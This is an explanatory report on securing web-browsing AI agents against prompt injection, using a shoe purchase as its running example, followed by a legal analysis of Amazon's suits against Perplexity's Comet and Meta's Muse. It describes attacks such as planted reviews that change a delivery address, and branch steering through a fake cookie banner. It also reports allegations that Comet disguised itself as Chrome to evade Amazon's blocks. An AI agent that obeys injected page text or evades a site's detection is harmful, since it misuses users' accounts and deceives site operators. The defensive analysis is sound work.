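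In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, Constable and Hadley (2026) told the committee responsible for Unicode, the standard for text characters, that using invisible characters to embed metadata in text violates its rules for those characters. They suspect that the EU's AI Act contributed to the urgency behind the method, because Article 50 requires AI providers to mark generated text in a form that machines can detect. They expected Microsoft to argue that plain text should be exempt.

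An ordinary review has no credential because nothing signs the text a customer types into the shop's website. The shop could sign the finished page, but it would then be signing the customer's words as its own, and scripts would change the page after it arrived. Credentials are also optional and easy to remove, so their absence reveals little. An agent that rejected all unsigned text could hardly use the web.

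### Who would have to adopt it

An agent provider can adopt INTACT alone, since it runs in an unmodified browser and needs no help from websites. The provider's agents would be slower, but it has the most to lose if they become known for leaking customers' data. Browser makers could strengthen the method. INTACT currently records authorship with code that runs alongside the page's scripts, and a hostile script could tamper with it. Iqbal proposes moving the recording into the browser itself, where page scripts can't reach it.

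Having site operators label content takes little work, but they have less incentive to do it. An operator has to maintain the labels, while users and agent providers get much of the benefit. A marketplace that sells prominent positions to its sellers may even lose money if agents ignore everything it marks as untrusted. Nikolić and colleagues compare their proposed labels to Content Security Policy, a standard that lets a site tell browsers which scripts they may run. Iqbal cites the same standard as a warning, because sites have adopted it slowly and incompletely. He adds that an operator can't label everything in advance, since third-party scripts add content after the page has loaded.

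A similar label already exists for WebMCP, a proposed interface that lets websites offer agents ready-made functions, or tools, such as "search reviews". Chrome for Developers (2026) asks sites to add `untrustedContentHint` to any tool that returns user-generated or outside content. The hint applies to everything the tool returns, so the shop would need separate tools for its prices and its reviews. The hint is only a signal, and the agent has to decide what to do with it. The Web Machine Learning Community Group, which publishes the WebMCP specification, states that the specification is not on the path to becoming an official web standard. Search Engine Journal reported that WebMCP was still in a Chrome trial and that most websites offered no tools.

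Bandara and colleagues propose a new page format for agents that would require more of publishers. Each page would include a signed history of its text and a statement of how closely a person supervised its production. This addresses their concern that AI systems increasingly learn from each other's output. It would be less useful for the shoe purchase, because a person can write a dishonest review without AI.

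Content Credentials have the widest support from large companies. IPTC's *C2PA FAQs* list Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI on the steering committee, along with more than 400 other member organisations. A news publisher has good reason to sign its photographs, because readers can then recognise a forgery, but someone who plants a false review has no reason to label it as false. Records that the browser, the agent provider or the shop can make without the writer's cooperation are therefore more useful to an agent on the open web.

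## Limiting what a misled agent can do

Correctly labeling a stranger's review protects nobody unless a rule uses the label. Several designs assume that a page will eventually mislead the model, so they limit the consequences with ordinary program code, which runs the same way whatever text the page contains.

OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends assessing an agent by its "maximum completed effect", the most serious thing it can do before it needs another independent decision. An agent buying shoes with the user's full login could order anything the shop sells and send it anywhere. Good limits would allow only the purchase the user asked for. For such limits to hold, every action has to pass a check, and the check has to refuse anything its rules don't allow. Christodorescu and colleagues take both principles from operating system design.

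Researchers often test these designs on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated bank, travel, office and messaging accounts. It measures how many tasks an agent completes when it isn't under attack and how often attacks succeed. Its agents call ready-made functions, such as "send email", instead of clicking through web pages, so the results apply only partly to web agents.

### Planning before reading

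CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, finishes the agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted text. It builds on a 2023 proposal by Willison to divide the work between two models. One plans but never sees untrusted text, and the other reads untrusted text but can't act. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension of CaMeL, describes the mechanism. If the shop offered functions for searching and ordering, the purchase could go as follows:

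1. The planning model receives the user's request and a list of functions. It writes a short program that searches for running shoes in size 42, drops those that cost $120 or more with delivery, picks the pair with the best reviews and orders it to the saved address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. When the program needs something from free text, such as a reviewer's opinion of the fit, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model. The answer becomes the value of a variable, which the planning model doesn't see.
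4. The interpreter tags each value with its source.
5. Before each function call, the interpreter applies a policy to the tags. The policy for orders could refuse any delivery address that came from a web page.

A review that tells the agent to order through another link can't add a line to this program, but it can change a value the program uses. Steps 4 and 5 exist for that reason. If the user had asked the agent to send the shoes to the address in a friend's latest email, the plan would be correct, but a forged email could supply the wrong address.

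This protection makes the agent less flexible. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that strict designs such as CaMeL have reduced task completion by up to 30% on *AgentDojo*. For example, a CaMeL agent can't work through a to-do list it hasn't read yet, because the list determines what the program should contain.

### Labels that follow the data

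*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the planner work step by step and tracks what has influenced it. Each piece of data has an integrity label, T for trusted or U for untrusted, and anything the agent derives from both kinds is labeled U. Trusted data may go wherever untrusted data may go, but untrusted data may not go everywhere trusted data may. This ordering is written T ⊑ U.

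Each action has a policy that sets the least trusted label it accepts for the decision to act and for each input. Suppose the decision has label ℓ and the inputs have labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, while the policy's limits are π for the decision and π₁ to πₙ for the inputs. The action runs only if

ℓ ⊑ π and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every input i

A policy for ordering the shoes might look like this:

| Part of the order | Source | Label | Limit in the policy | Result |
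|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to order | User's request | T | T | Passes |
| Size 42 | User's request | T | T | Passes |
| Delivery address | User's saved details | T | T | Passes |
| Product number | Shop's page | U | U | Passes |
| Price, $112 | Shop's page | U | U | Passes |
| Different address | Customer review | U | T | Blocked |

The user can't know the price in advance, so the policy has to accept an untrusted one. A separate check must therefore compare the amount the shop will actually charge with the user's limit.

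The decision to order now depends on the price, so its label should become U, which would block every purchase. Costa and colleagues solve this by recording how much information a value can carry. The answer to "Is the total under $120?" is untrusted, but it can only be yes or no, so a policy may accept it where it would refuse free text. As with masked reviews, a hostile page could then cause a wrong answer but couldn't pass on an instruction.

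Other labels list who may read a piece of data. If only the user and the shop may read the home address, the agent can't type it into a form on the reviewer's website. When the agent combines two texts, only those allowed to read both can receive the result.

If the planner read the reviews directly, all its later decisions would be untrusted and it could no longer place an order. FIDES therefore replaces untrusted text with variable names. The planner can pass a variable to a function without reading the text, or query a quarantined model about it. It can also read the text directly, but its later actions are then restricted.

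Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on *AgentDojo* in 2025, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, and none succeeded against FIDES with its policies. However, FIDES completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four kinds of account, compared with 84% for the ordinary agent without policies. Many of the failures were intended. For example, some banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policies forbid. Replacing GPT-4o with o1, a stronger model, raised completion on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%, so part of the loss came from GPT-4o's difficulty using variables.

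### Limits on sites and actions

Chrome applies limits to whole sites. For each task, its design has a set of read-only origins, whose content the agent may see, and a set of read-writable origins, where it may also click and type. If the user asks the agent to read a running magazine and buy from the shop, the magazine could be read-only and the shop read-writable. The user's webmail would be in neither set, so a misled agent couldn't open it.

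A separate gating function decides which origins the task needs, without access to any web content. Parker also describes a fixed check on web addresses that the model composes. Chrome allows only known, public addresses, because a misled agent could hide private data in a link.

A second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each action the planner proposes. It sees a description of the action but not the page, and it vetoes actions that don't serve the user's goal. Hostile text can't reach it directly, but it can still misjudge an action.

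The first version Chrome released tracked only read-writable origins. In August, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) again presented the critic and the origin limits as central to Chrome's design. Neither Berschadski nor Parker gives figures for attacks stopped or tasks completed, so outsiders can't compare Chrome's design with the research systems.

Limits on origins are also coarse. The agent needs to click and type on the shop's site, where it could also change the delivery address. A narrower rule must account for what each click does. ceLLMate, a research system that Christodorescu and colleagues discuss, checks the message the browser sends to the site after a click. An order message contains the size, quantity and address, so a rule can refer to them. But ceLLMate relies on the site's developers to explain what these messages mean.

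*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn each request into a policy that ordinary code enforces, much like the translated rules South and colleagues describe. For the shoe purchase, the policy could allow searches and one order that meets the user's limits on size, price and address, and Progent would block everything else.

The model may propose changes as the agent learns more. Before a change takes effect, a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the old policy P with the new policy P′. If A(P) is the set of actions that P allows, Progent accepts the change automatically when

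A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The new policy may remove permissions but may not add any without approval. Progent would accept a policy that limits the order to the shop the agent has chosen. It would require approval if a review persuaded the model to allow a second delivery address.

On *AgentDojo*, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, a benchmark with ten agent scenarios, the success rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. The agents completed about as many tasks as before. In these tests, Progent automatically approved every request for more permissions, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the policies on *AgentDojo*, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the proposed changes on that benchmark would have needed approval.

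Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a simpler test. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties unless a person or another reliable check supervises it:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

The shoe agent has all three, because it reads reviews, uses the saved address and card, and places an order. The provider could remove its access to private data by having it do the research in a browser without logins. Buying the shoes in a fresh session would bring the problem back, since the product page contains the same reviews. Meta would then have a person confirm the purchase. The rule is a design guideline with no completion or attack rate of its own, and Meta warns that an agent that follows it can still make mistakes or give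 the user false information.

### Why open-ended browsing is harder

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one fixed sequence of actions completes it whatever the agent finds. Ordering a known product through a shop's own functions is nearly data-independent. Finding the shoes on the open web is not, because the next step depends on what the page shows. The size may be sold out, a cookie banner may cover the menu, or the shop may ask for the visitor's country.

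Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a screen. The planner can't see the screen, so it writes a program in advance with branches for what might appear there. The program includes questions such as "Is a cookie banner visible?", which a quarantined model answers from a screenshot. Each answer determines which branch runs. These programs contained an average of 41 function calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches on *AgentDojo*.

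Foerster and colleagues tested this on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop and browser tasks. They used 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without isolation. With isolation, the agent solved 28% of them on the first attempt and 57% within five attempts. The second figure applies only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded, and a user can't let an agent make the same purchase five times to find out. Results depended mainly on the planning model, so newer models may lose less performance.

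Isolation also left a weakness that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They placed a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The agent's program already included a step for closing cookie banners, so the agent clicked the advertisement and landed on the attacker's site, even though the attacker hadn't added any instruction to the plan. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's markup and consulting another model, but neither method reliably stopped such attacks.

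A policy based on trust labels is also hard to apply to clicks. It can require the address passed to an "order" function to be trusted, but a click's only inputs are two coordinates, so the policy has no address to check.

### Asking the user

When the rules can't settle whether an action is safe, the harness can ask the user. Chrome asks before the agent visits a site on a list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical portals, and before the agent signs in with a saved password. Berschadski describes explicit approval as a requirement for high-stakes actions such as payments, whereas Parker promised only an attempt to pause.

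An approval request should describe the consequence of the action. OpenAI recommends showing the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. For example, the request could read "Pay shop.example $118 for one pair of shoes, size 42, delivered to your home". A request to "allow this click" would give the user little to judge. Kolluri and colleagues would also show where the information came from. They warn that attackers may try to manipulate the request itself, and a misleading product name could be enough to do so.

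Even clear permission requests lose their effect when people see too many of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

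A test with dangerous commands is more informative. According to the website Hyrax, Anthropic's testers stopped 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier stopped 89%. People caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it used the comparison to justify replacing manual approval as the default. The commands also came from programming work, and a shopper who sees one request a week, with a price in it, may read more carefully.

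Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual requests. Users may disagree with plans more often, but the difference suggests that they read the plans. This favours designs such as CaMeL, where the user can inspect the whole program before it runs.

Kolluri and colleagues also reduce the number of requests by letting the user approve information once. For example, if the user confirms that an email containing ten errands is trustworthy, the agent can carry out all ten without asking again. But if the user is wrong, the agent will trust a hostile sentence in that email as much as it trusts the errands.

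If a person must approve every risky step, the agent can still search, compare prices and fill the basket on its own. The user confirms only the purchase and perhaps the login, which preserves most of the time savings. This works badly when the agent is meant to buy the shoes overnight if the price drops, and Meta acknowledges that such background tasks don't fit its rule well. Approving the last step also can't undo an earlier disclosure, so the harness has to limit what the agent sends to other sites before then.

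### Usefulness and guarantees

Strict limits can do more harm than good when a model already resists the attacks. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested two current models on banking tasks from *AgentDojo*. All 20 attacks on each model failed, even without a defence. Adding a strict list of permitted payees reduced task completion from 100% to 80%, because the list blocked a legitimate payment to someone new. Users who shop at unfamiliar stores would have their payments blocked in the same way.

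This test used only 20 attacks of one known type, so it provides little evidence about adaptive attackers like those who beat most of the defences that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues examined. Code that rejects every delivery address from a web page works however the attacker words the request, and no model training currently offers that assurance.

Kolluri and colleagues add that the usual comparison is unfair to strict designs, because an ordinary agent gets credit for every task it completes, even though a cautious provider would make it ask for approval before each consequential action. They counted only the tasks that agents finished without any approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the ordinary agent completed 24.3% of the *AgentDojo* tasks, FIDES 50.1%, and their own system, PRUDENTIA, 59.1%. PRUDENTIA extends FIDES by telling the planner about the policies, so that it can avoid opening untrusted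 text unnecessarily.

No attack succeeded against PRUDENTIA on WASP, a benchmark for browser agents with copies of GitLab and Reddit, and the agent never needed approval. Against an ordinary agent, 15% to 61% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model and site. But the agents only had to post a comment or upvote a post, which they could do without reading any untrusted text. A task that requires reading such text, such as buying shoes based on reviews, would be a harder test.

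The argument about approvals is weaker where a provider uses an automatic reviewer, as Anthropic now does by default for many users of Claude Code. An agent with such a reviewer rarely asks a person for approval, so strict rules prevent few requests. In exchange, the provider accepts that the reviewer will miss some dangerous actions, as Anthropic's classifier did with 11% of the commands in its test.

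The guarantee depends on people writing the right rules and labels. *NOMOS* (2026) turns a written policy into checks on an agent's function calls. Its checks let none of the attackers' targeted actions through on the banking and messaging tasks, where 44% to 71% of attacks succeeded without a defence. On the travel tasks, a planted calendar event got through because the check was weaker than the written rule.

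The evidence supports strict limits on a few actions, such as paying, changing an address or sending personal data to a new recipient. These actions are hard to reverse, and a program can check them if the site or harness identifies them reliably. Applying the same limits to everything the agent reads would prevent many useful tasks.

### Permitted actions that are still wrong

In the *NOMOS* tests, planted text diverted some payments to people the user had paid before. The rules allowed payments to known payees, so the checks let these payments through. In another case, the agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named in the request, which the written policy didn't forbid.

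OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and finds that a subscription is about to expire. Even if the agent is allowed to pay this supplier and the amount is within its limit, renewing would commit the company to a contract that nobody asked the agent to sign. A rule could cover this case once someone had thought of it, but Chen and colleagues argue that nobody can fully specify an agent's acceptable behaviour in advance, because users often leave their intentions unclear and the agent plans as it works.

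Limits on sites have the same weakness. If the user allows any shop that sells running shoes, a counterfeit shop may qualify, like the fake Walmart store that Iqbal mentions. The agent can also choose badly without any attacker, for instance by paying $119 for shoes that another permitted shop sells for $80. The user could then return the shoes, if the shop accepts returns.

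## Whether a website may refuse a user's agent

A website may object to an agent even when the agent does exactly what its user wants. Suppose a user lets an agent sign in to their account at a large shop to buy shoes, but the shop's terms forbid AI agents. The user is entitled to use the account and order shoes, but the account is on the shop's computers. The question is whether the user's permission is enough or the agent also needs the shop's.

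The main US decision so far is *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* (2026), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. The court lifted an order that would have kept Perplexity's Comet out of Amazon's shop, but its reasoning may not protect other agents.

### What the law means by unauthorised access

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US federal law against unauthorised access to computers. Congress passed the first version in 1984 to stop hackers, and it protected only government computers and those holding financial or national security data. It now covers any computer used in interstate commerce, which includes a shop's web server. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, but it also lets victims sue. Under the provision Amazon relied on, the company suing must prove five things:

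1. The defendant intentionally accessed a computer.
2. The defendant had no authorization, or went beyond the access it had.
3. The defendant obtained information this way.
4. The information came from a protected computer.
5. The losses came to at least $5,000 within a year.

Courts have mostly argued about the second point. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Power ran a website that showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page. It rewarded users for inviting others and caused invitations to go out to their Facebook friends. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop, and the Ninth Circuit held Power liable for continuing after the letter. The users had agreed to the promotion, but the court ruled that Power "needed authorization both from individual Facebook users" and from Facebook (quoted in Wu 2026, *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*).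 If that rule applied to web agents, a shop could make any agent's further access unauthorized by writing to the agent's provider.

Courts read the CFAA more narrowly in two later cases. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had searched a licence plate database in return for money. He was entitled to use the database, but his department's policy forbade this use. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorized access, because the law is about whether a person may enter a system, or a part of it, not why. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit indicated that the CFAA probably doesn't forbid collecting profiles that anyone can view without logging in. An agent that compares prices on public product pages therefore runs little risk under this law, at least in the western states, unless it signs in.

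### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon dates the dispute to November 2024, when Perplexity offered a tool called Buy with Pro. According to Retail Insight Network, Amazon's complaint alleges that this tool placed orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Comet, which Perplexity released in 2025, used the customers' own accounts. Before the release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products could not enter its shop, and it repeated this afterwards. Amazon says it detected Comet in August 2025 and that Perplexity then released new versions to avoid detection.

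Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025. Its central accusation was that Perplexity failed to disclose when Comet was shopping for a customer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). The complaint also alleged that Comet presented itself as Google Chrome and bypassed Amazon's technical defences, according to JD Supra's *Amazon Claims It’s a Victim of AI Lockpicking*. Perplexity had chosen not to send a user-agent string that identified its agent. A string that did so would have let Amazon block the agent. The two companies still dispute whether Perplexity deliberately altered the string after Amazon first blocked Comet.

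Amazon also had commercial reasons to object. According to its complaint, as reported by RetailWire, advertisers pay only when people see their advertisements, so Amazon has to detect automated visits and not bill for them. Advertising brought in $68 billion the year before, around a tenth of Amazon's revenue, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). An agent told to find size 42 for under $120 may skip the sponsored listings. Perplexity argued that Amazon was less worried about security than about a competitor to its own shopping agents. Amazon could have had both motives, but whether Perplexity broke the CFAA doesn't depend on either.

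On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the case is decided. She had earlier indicated that the decision was close. Following *Power Ventures*, she found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Amazon could easily show losses because its employees had spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet.

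The injunction never took effect. Chesney delayed it for a week so that Perplexity could appeal, and the Ninth Circuit then suspended it during the appeal (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

### Which computer contacted Amazon

On 4 August, three appeal judges unanimously lifted the injunction. They thought Amazon was unlikely to prove the first of the five points, that Perplexity had accessed its computers at all. They concluded that the user had done so, with the help of Perplexity's software. This conclusion depends on how Comet works. If a user asked it to buy the running shoes on Amazon, the steps would be:

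1. The user types the request into Comet, which runs on the user's own laptop.
2. Comet requests the shoe page from Amazon and displays it. This request comes from the laptop.
3. The Assistant, Comet's built-in agent, takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
4. The servers send back an instruction, such as to select size 42.
5. Comet follows the instruction, and the laptop sends any resulting request to Amazon.

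Perplexity's servers receive pictures of Amazon's pages and help decide what to click, but they never contact Amazon. The judges found the clearest account of this in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the EFF, a digital rights group, filed with Firefox maker Mozilla and three other organisations.

The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, which means a person or a company. The Assistant is neither, so the Ninth Circuit treated it as a tool and considered whether Perplexity had used it to enter Amazon's computers. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court had described access as entering a computer system or a part of one. The Ninth Circuit held that receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not by themselves amount to entry.

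Because the CFAA is a criminal law, courts resolve real ambiguity in the defendant's favour under the rule of lenity. The judges added that, under Amazon's reading, its own customers could become accomplices to a federal crime by asking an agent to shop.

*Power Ventures* remains the law in the Ninth Circuit. The judges distinguished it because the earlier court had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers and had considered only whether that access was authorized. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the new ruling but notes that it isn't the reversal of *Power Ventures* that some had hoped for.

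Amazon's best argument was that Perplexity controls the Assistant. Perplexity had compared Comet to Apple's Safari, which can fill in a customer's address and card details at the checkout. Amazon replied that Safari doesn't navigate a shop by itself, whereas Perplexity's servers direct the Assistant from page to page. The judges agreed that the Assistant did more than a passive browser extension, but they didn't explain in detail why directing it doesn't count as access.

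The browser's location can't settle the question alone. A criminal who takes over a stranger's laptop and uses it to break into a bank has surely accessed the bank's computers, even though only the laptop contacted them. Comet differs because the user chose the software, owned the account and asked for the shoes. The judges did not decide whether Perplexity might, on other facts, "exercise control over the Assistant in such a way as to gain entry".

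Outside groups took an interest because the case could affect far more than shopping. EFF, which counsels programmers on legal risks, says large companies too often use the CFAA to bully newcomers that build useful tools. The ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University also supported Perplexity, in the *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). Trade groups for retailers, airlines and news publishers filed briefs too, but the judges did not discuss them.

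The same reasoning could apply to news publishers. If a subscriber's local agent opens a paywalled article and sends the text to its provider's servers, the subscriber's computer has still made the only request to the publisher. On that reasoning, the provider probably wouldn't have accessed the publisher's computers. The publisher might have a copyright claim over the copied article, but a shop would have little basis for a similar claim over the price of a pair of shoes.

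Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The ruling stands, but the judges were only predicting how Amazon's claim would fare, and the case went back to the district court.

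### When the browser runs on the provider's servers

Ten days later, Amazon was in a similar dispute with Meta, whose agent Muse runs in the cloud. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that the user can watch Muse's browser. But when Muse opens the shoe page, Meta's computer sends the request to Amazon.

Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's shop from Muse, and Meta declined. On the evening of 20 September, Amazon began to block the agent. Bishop (2026) first reported the block in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Users who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated conditions they had accepted.

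Amazon says that Meta never told it Muse would visit, that Muse doesn't identify itself, and that Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Meta promises that Muse never sees the passwords it uses, but Meta still stores them, so the promise doesn't resolve the complaint about credentials.

The August ruling gives Meta less protection than it gives Perplexity. The table compares Comet and Muse with two earlier programs that the Ninth Circuit discussed. One, BrandTotal's UpVoice, was a browser extension that passively recorded what Facebook showed its users.

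| Software | What it did | Whose computers contacted the site | Position under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power's promotion | Caused messages to go to users' Facebook friends | Power's, as the court assumed | Power was liable once Facebook had told it to stop |
| UpVoice (2021 version) | Recorded data that Facebook had already sent to the user | The user's | A district court declined to impose liability |
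| Comet | Moved through Amazon's pages at the user's request | The user's | Amazon is unlikely to prove access by Perplexity |
| Muse | Does the same from a browser in the cloud | Meta's | Undecided |

If a court found that Meta had accessed Amazon's computers, it would next have to decide whether that access was authorized. *Power Ventures* would favour Amazon on this question, because Amazon has told Meta that Muse isn't welcome, much as Facebook told Power to stop.

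Meta could still argue that the user is the one who visits the shop, through a computer in Meta's data centre. Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments on the ruling alongside McCarthy, cites the *Cablevision* case, in which a television company recorded programmes for its customers on its own equipment. The court held that the customers made the recordings because they pressed the button. That was a copyright case, so it doesn't settle what access means under the CFAA, but it shows that a court can attribute an action to the user even when the machine that performs it is elsewhere.

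Goldman's other example, *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), is less helpful to Meta. The facts are murky, but as Goldman understands them, ticket brokers operated RMG's software themselves, while RMG passed their requests through its own internet addresses to make them harder to block. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories. Goldman expects courts to examine closely what each provider does to help its users, and to hold it responsible if that help exceeds a limit that nobody has yet defined. Providers would then face inconsistent rulings, and high legal costs even when they win.

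Wu wants courts to ask about purpose instead of location. A court would presume that an agent carrying out its user's task has the user's right to enter, so Muse could sign in and buy the shoes. The shop could defeat the presumption by showing that the provider had used the visit for its own ends, for example if Meta had used the same login to copy prices for its own shopping service.

An advantage of this test is that a provider couldn't change its legal position by moving the browser from a data centre to a laptop. The test also fits *Power Ventures*, since the messages to users' friends advertised Power. But the shop can't see the user's instruction, so it often can't tell who a visit is for. Wu answers that the shop can examine the requests that reach its servers and learn the rest in a lawsuit, which is slow and expensive. Visits with mixed purposes are even harder to judge. A provider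 might buy the shoes as asked and then keep the screenshots to train its next model, and it isn't clear whether that later use would make the original visit unauthorised.

### Where this leaves the user

Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring CFAA claims against its customers, if they are the ones who accessed its site. Such claims would probably fail. Customers have valid logins, and *Van Buren* suggests that someone who may enter a system doesn't violate the CFAA by breaking a rule about how to use it, though the Supreme Court left open whether breaking such a rule could ever be a violation. The Ninth Circuit also thought it unlikely that Congress meant to criminalize shopping with Comet. In a civil case, Amazon would also have to show $5,000 in losses, which a single purchase is unlikely to cause.

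Contract terms are a more realistic threat. In a footnote, the Ninth Circuit wrote that its ruling doesn't stop Amazon from controlling access through its terms of service. Customers accept these terms when they create an account, and according to Wu, the terms allow Amazon to close the accounts of people who use AI agents in breach of them. He found nothing in the court record to suggest that Amazon had done this to anyone using Comet. Amazon has a good reason not to, since these people are its paying customers. But a user whose account is closed over a single errand could lose stored orders, returns and subscriptions.

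Goldman doesn't think there is an easy answer. If every website can forbid agents in its terms and enforce the ban in court, people could face serious legal trouble for running an ordinary errand without first checking each site's rules. But Amazon had clearly said it didn't want these agents, and site operators need some way to keep out visitors who do real harm. He expects operators to claim more power than they need, whatever the law allows them.

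### Contract, trespass and state law

Amazon has already changed its approach. It began to block Muse on 20 September and filed an amended complaint against Perplexity the next day. Constantin reports that both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court with a statement that server evidence contradicts. If that statement concerned which computers contact Amazon, the accusation could matter a great deal, because the judges limited their ruling to the facts before them.

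A contract claim against Perplexity is less direct than one against a customer. Amazon would have to show that Perplexity had accepted the terms, perhaps when it opened the accounts for Buy with Pro, or that it had wrongly led customers to break them. LinkedIn succeeded with a contract claim against hiQ later in 2022, after doing badly under the CFAA, so a site operator that loses on hacking law can still win on contract.

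Amazon would also need better evidence of harm. It had told the Ninth Circuit that Comet might not choose the best price, delivery method or product, which could damage Amazon's standing with customers. The judges called this evidence weak and the harm abstract. They also found it unclear how far customers would blame the Assistant for a worse shopping experience, since they had chosen to use it. The security evidence did not impress the judges either. Only one of the risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and it wasn't Amazon's. Perplexity said that it had dealt with the risks and that the expert had been unable to reproduce them fully. Amazon needed to show how prompt injection, a serious problem for agents in general, was likely to harm Amazon itself.

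A website might also sue for trespass to chattels, an old claim for interfering with someone else's property. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's highest court held that unwanted emails were not a trespass unless they damaged a computer or impaired how it worked. An agent that opens a dozen pages to buy shoes puts no more load on a shop's servers than a person does. Thousands of agents checking the same price every minute might impair those servers, so the claim suits heavy traffic better than an ordinary purchase.

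California also has a computer access law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. It covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else's access, which seems broad enough to include Perplexity. The Ninth Circuit nevertheless reached the same result as under the CFAA, because it again identified the user as the person responsible. California courts could read the state law differently, and other federal appeals courts don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit on the CFAA.

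An earlier case under the California law may help providers whose agents run in the cloud. Rimini, a software support company, used its own automated tools to download Oracle's support materials for customers who had a right to them, although Oracle's terms prohibited the method. According to Wu, the Ninth Circuit held in 2018 that using a prohibited method doesn't break the state's law when the customer is allowed to have the data. The same reasoning could apply when Muse looks up a user's past orders, but placing a new order goes beyond taking data.

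Even Comet's position could weaken if it acted more independently. The judges wrote that the Assistant relies on both the user's direction and instructions from Perplexity's servers. Suppose an agent detects that its user's running shoes are wearing out and orders a replacement overnight. The user gave general permission months ago but didn't ask for this visit to the store's website. A court might still treat the agent as the user's tool, but the provider's software would have made many more of the decisions. The judges expressly limited their opinion to the technology described in this case and did not rule on whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs.

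### Amazon's own shopping agent

Amazon said in its statement on Muse, which Constantin quotes, that third-party shopping applications should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". It compared them to food delivery apps, which work with the restaurants whose meals they sell.

Amazon hasn't always followed this principle itself. Its Buy for Me feature places orders on other retailers' websites for Amazon customers. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026) reports that Sarah Burzio, who sells stationery but not on Amazon, noticed orders around Christmas 2025 from anonymous email addresses ending in buyforme.amazon. Amazon had copied her product listings without asking. She didn't mind at first, because the orders brought in customers, but then people began to complain.

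Burzio's experience is awkward for Amazon, but it also supports part of Amazon's argument. A shop gets the complaints when someone else's software misdescribes its products, so it has reason to want a say over agents even if it loses no advertising revenue. The case for letting a shop refuse an agent is weaker when an existing customer sends the agent to an existing account, because the customer has chosen the shop, can see its real product pages and knows that the agent picked the product.

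### Why agents have little reason to identify themselves

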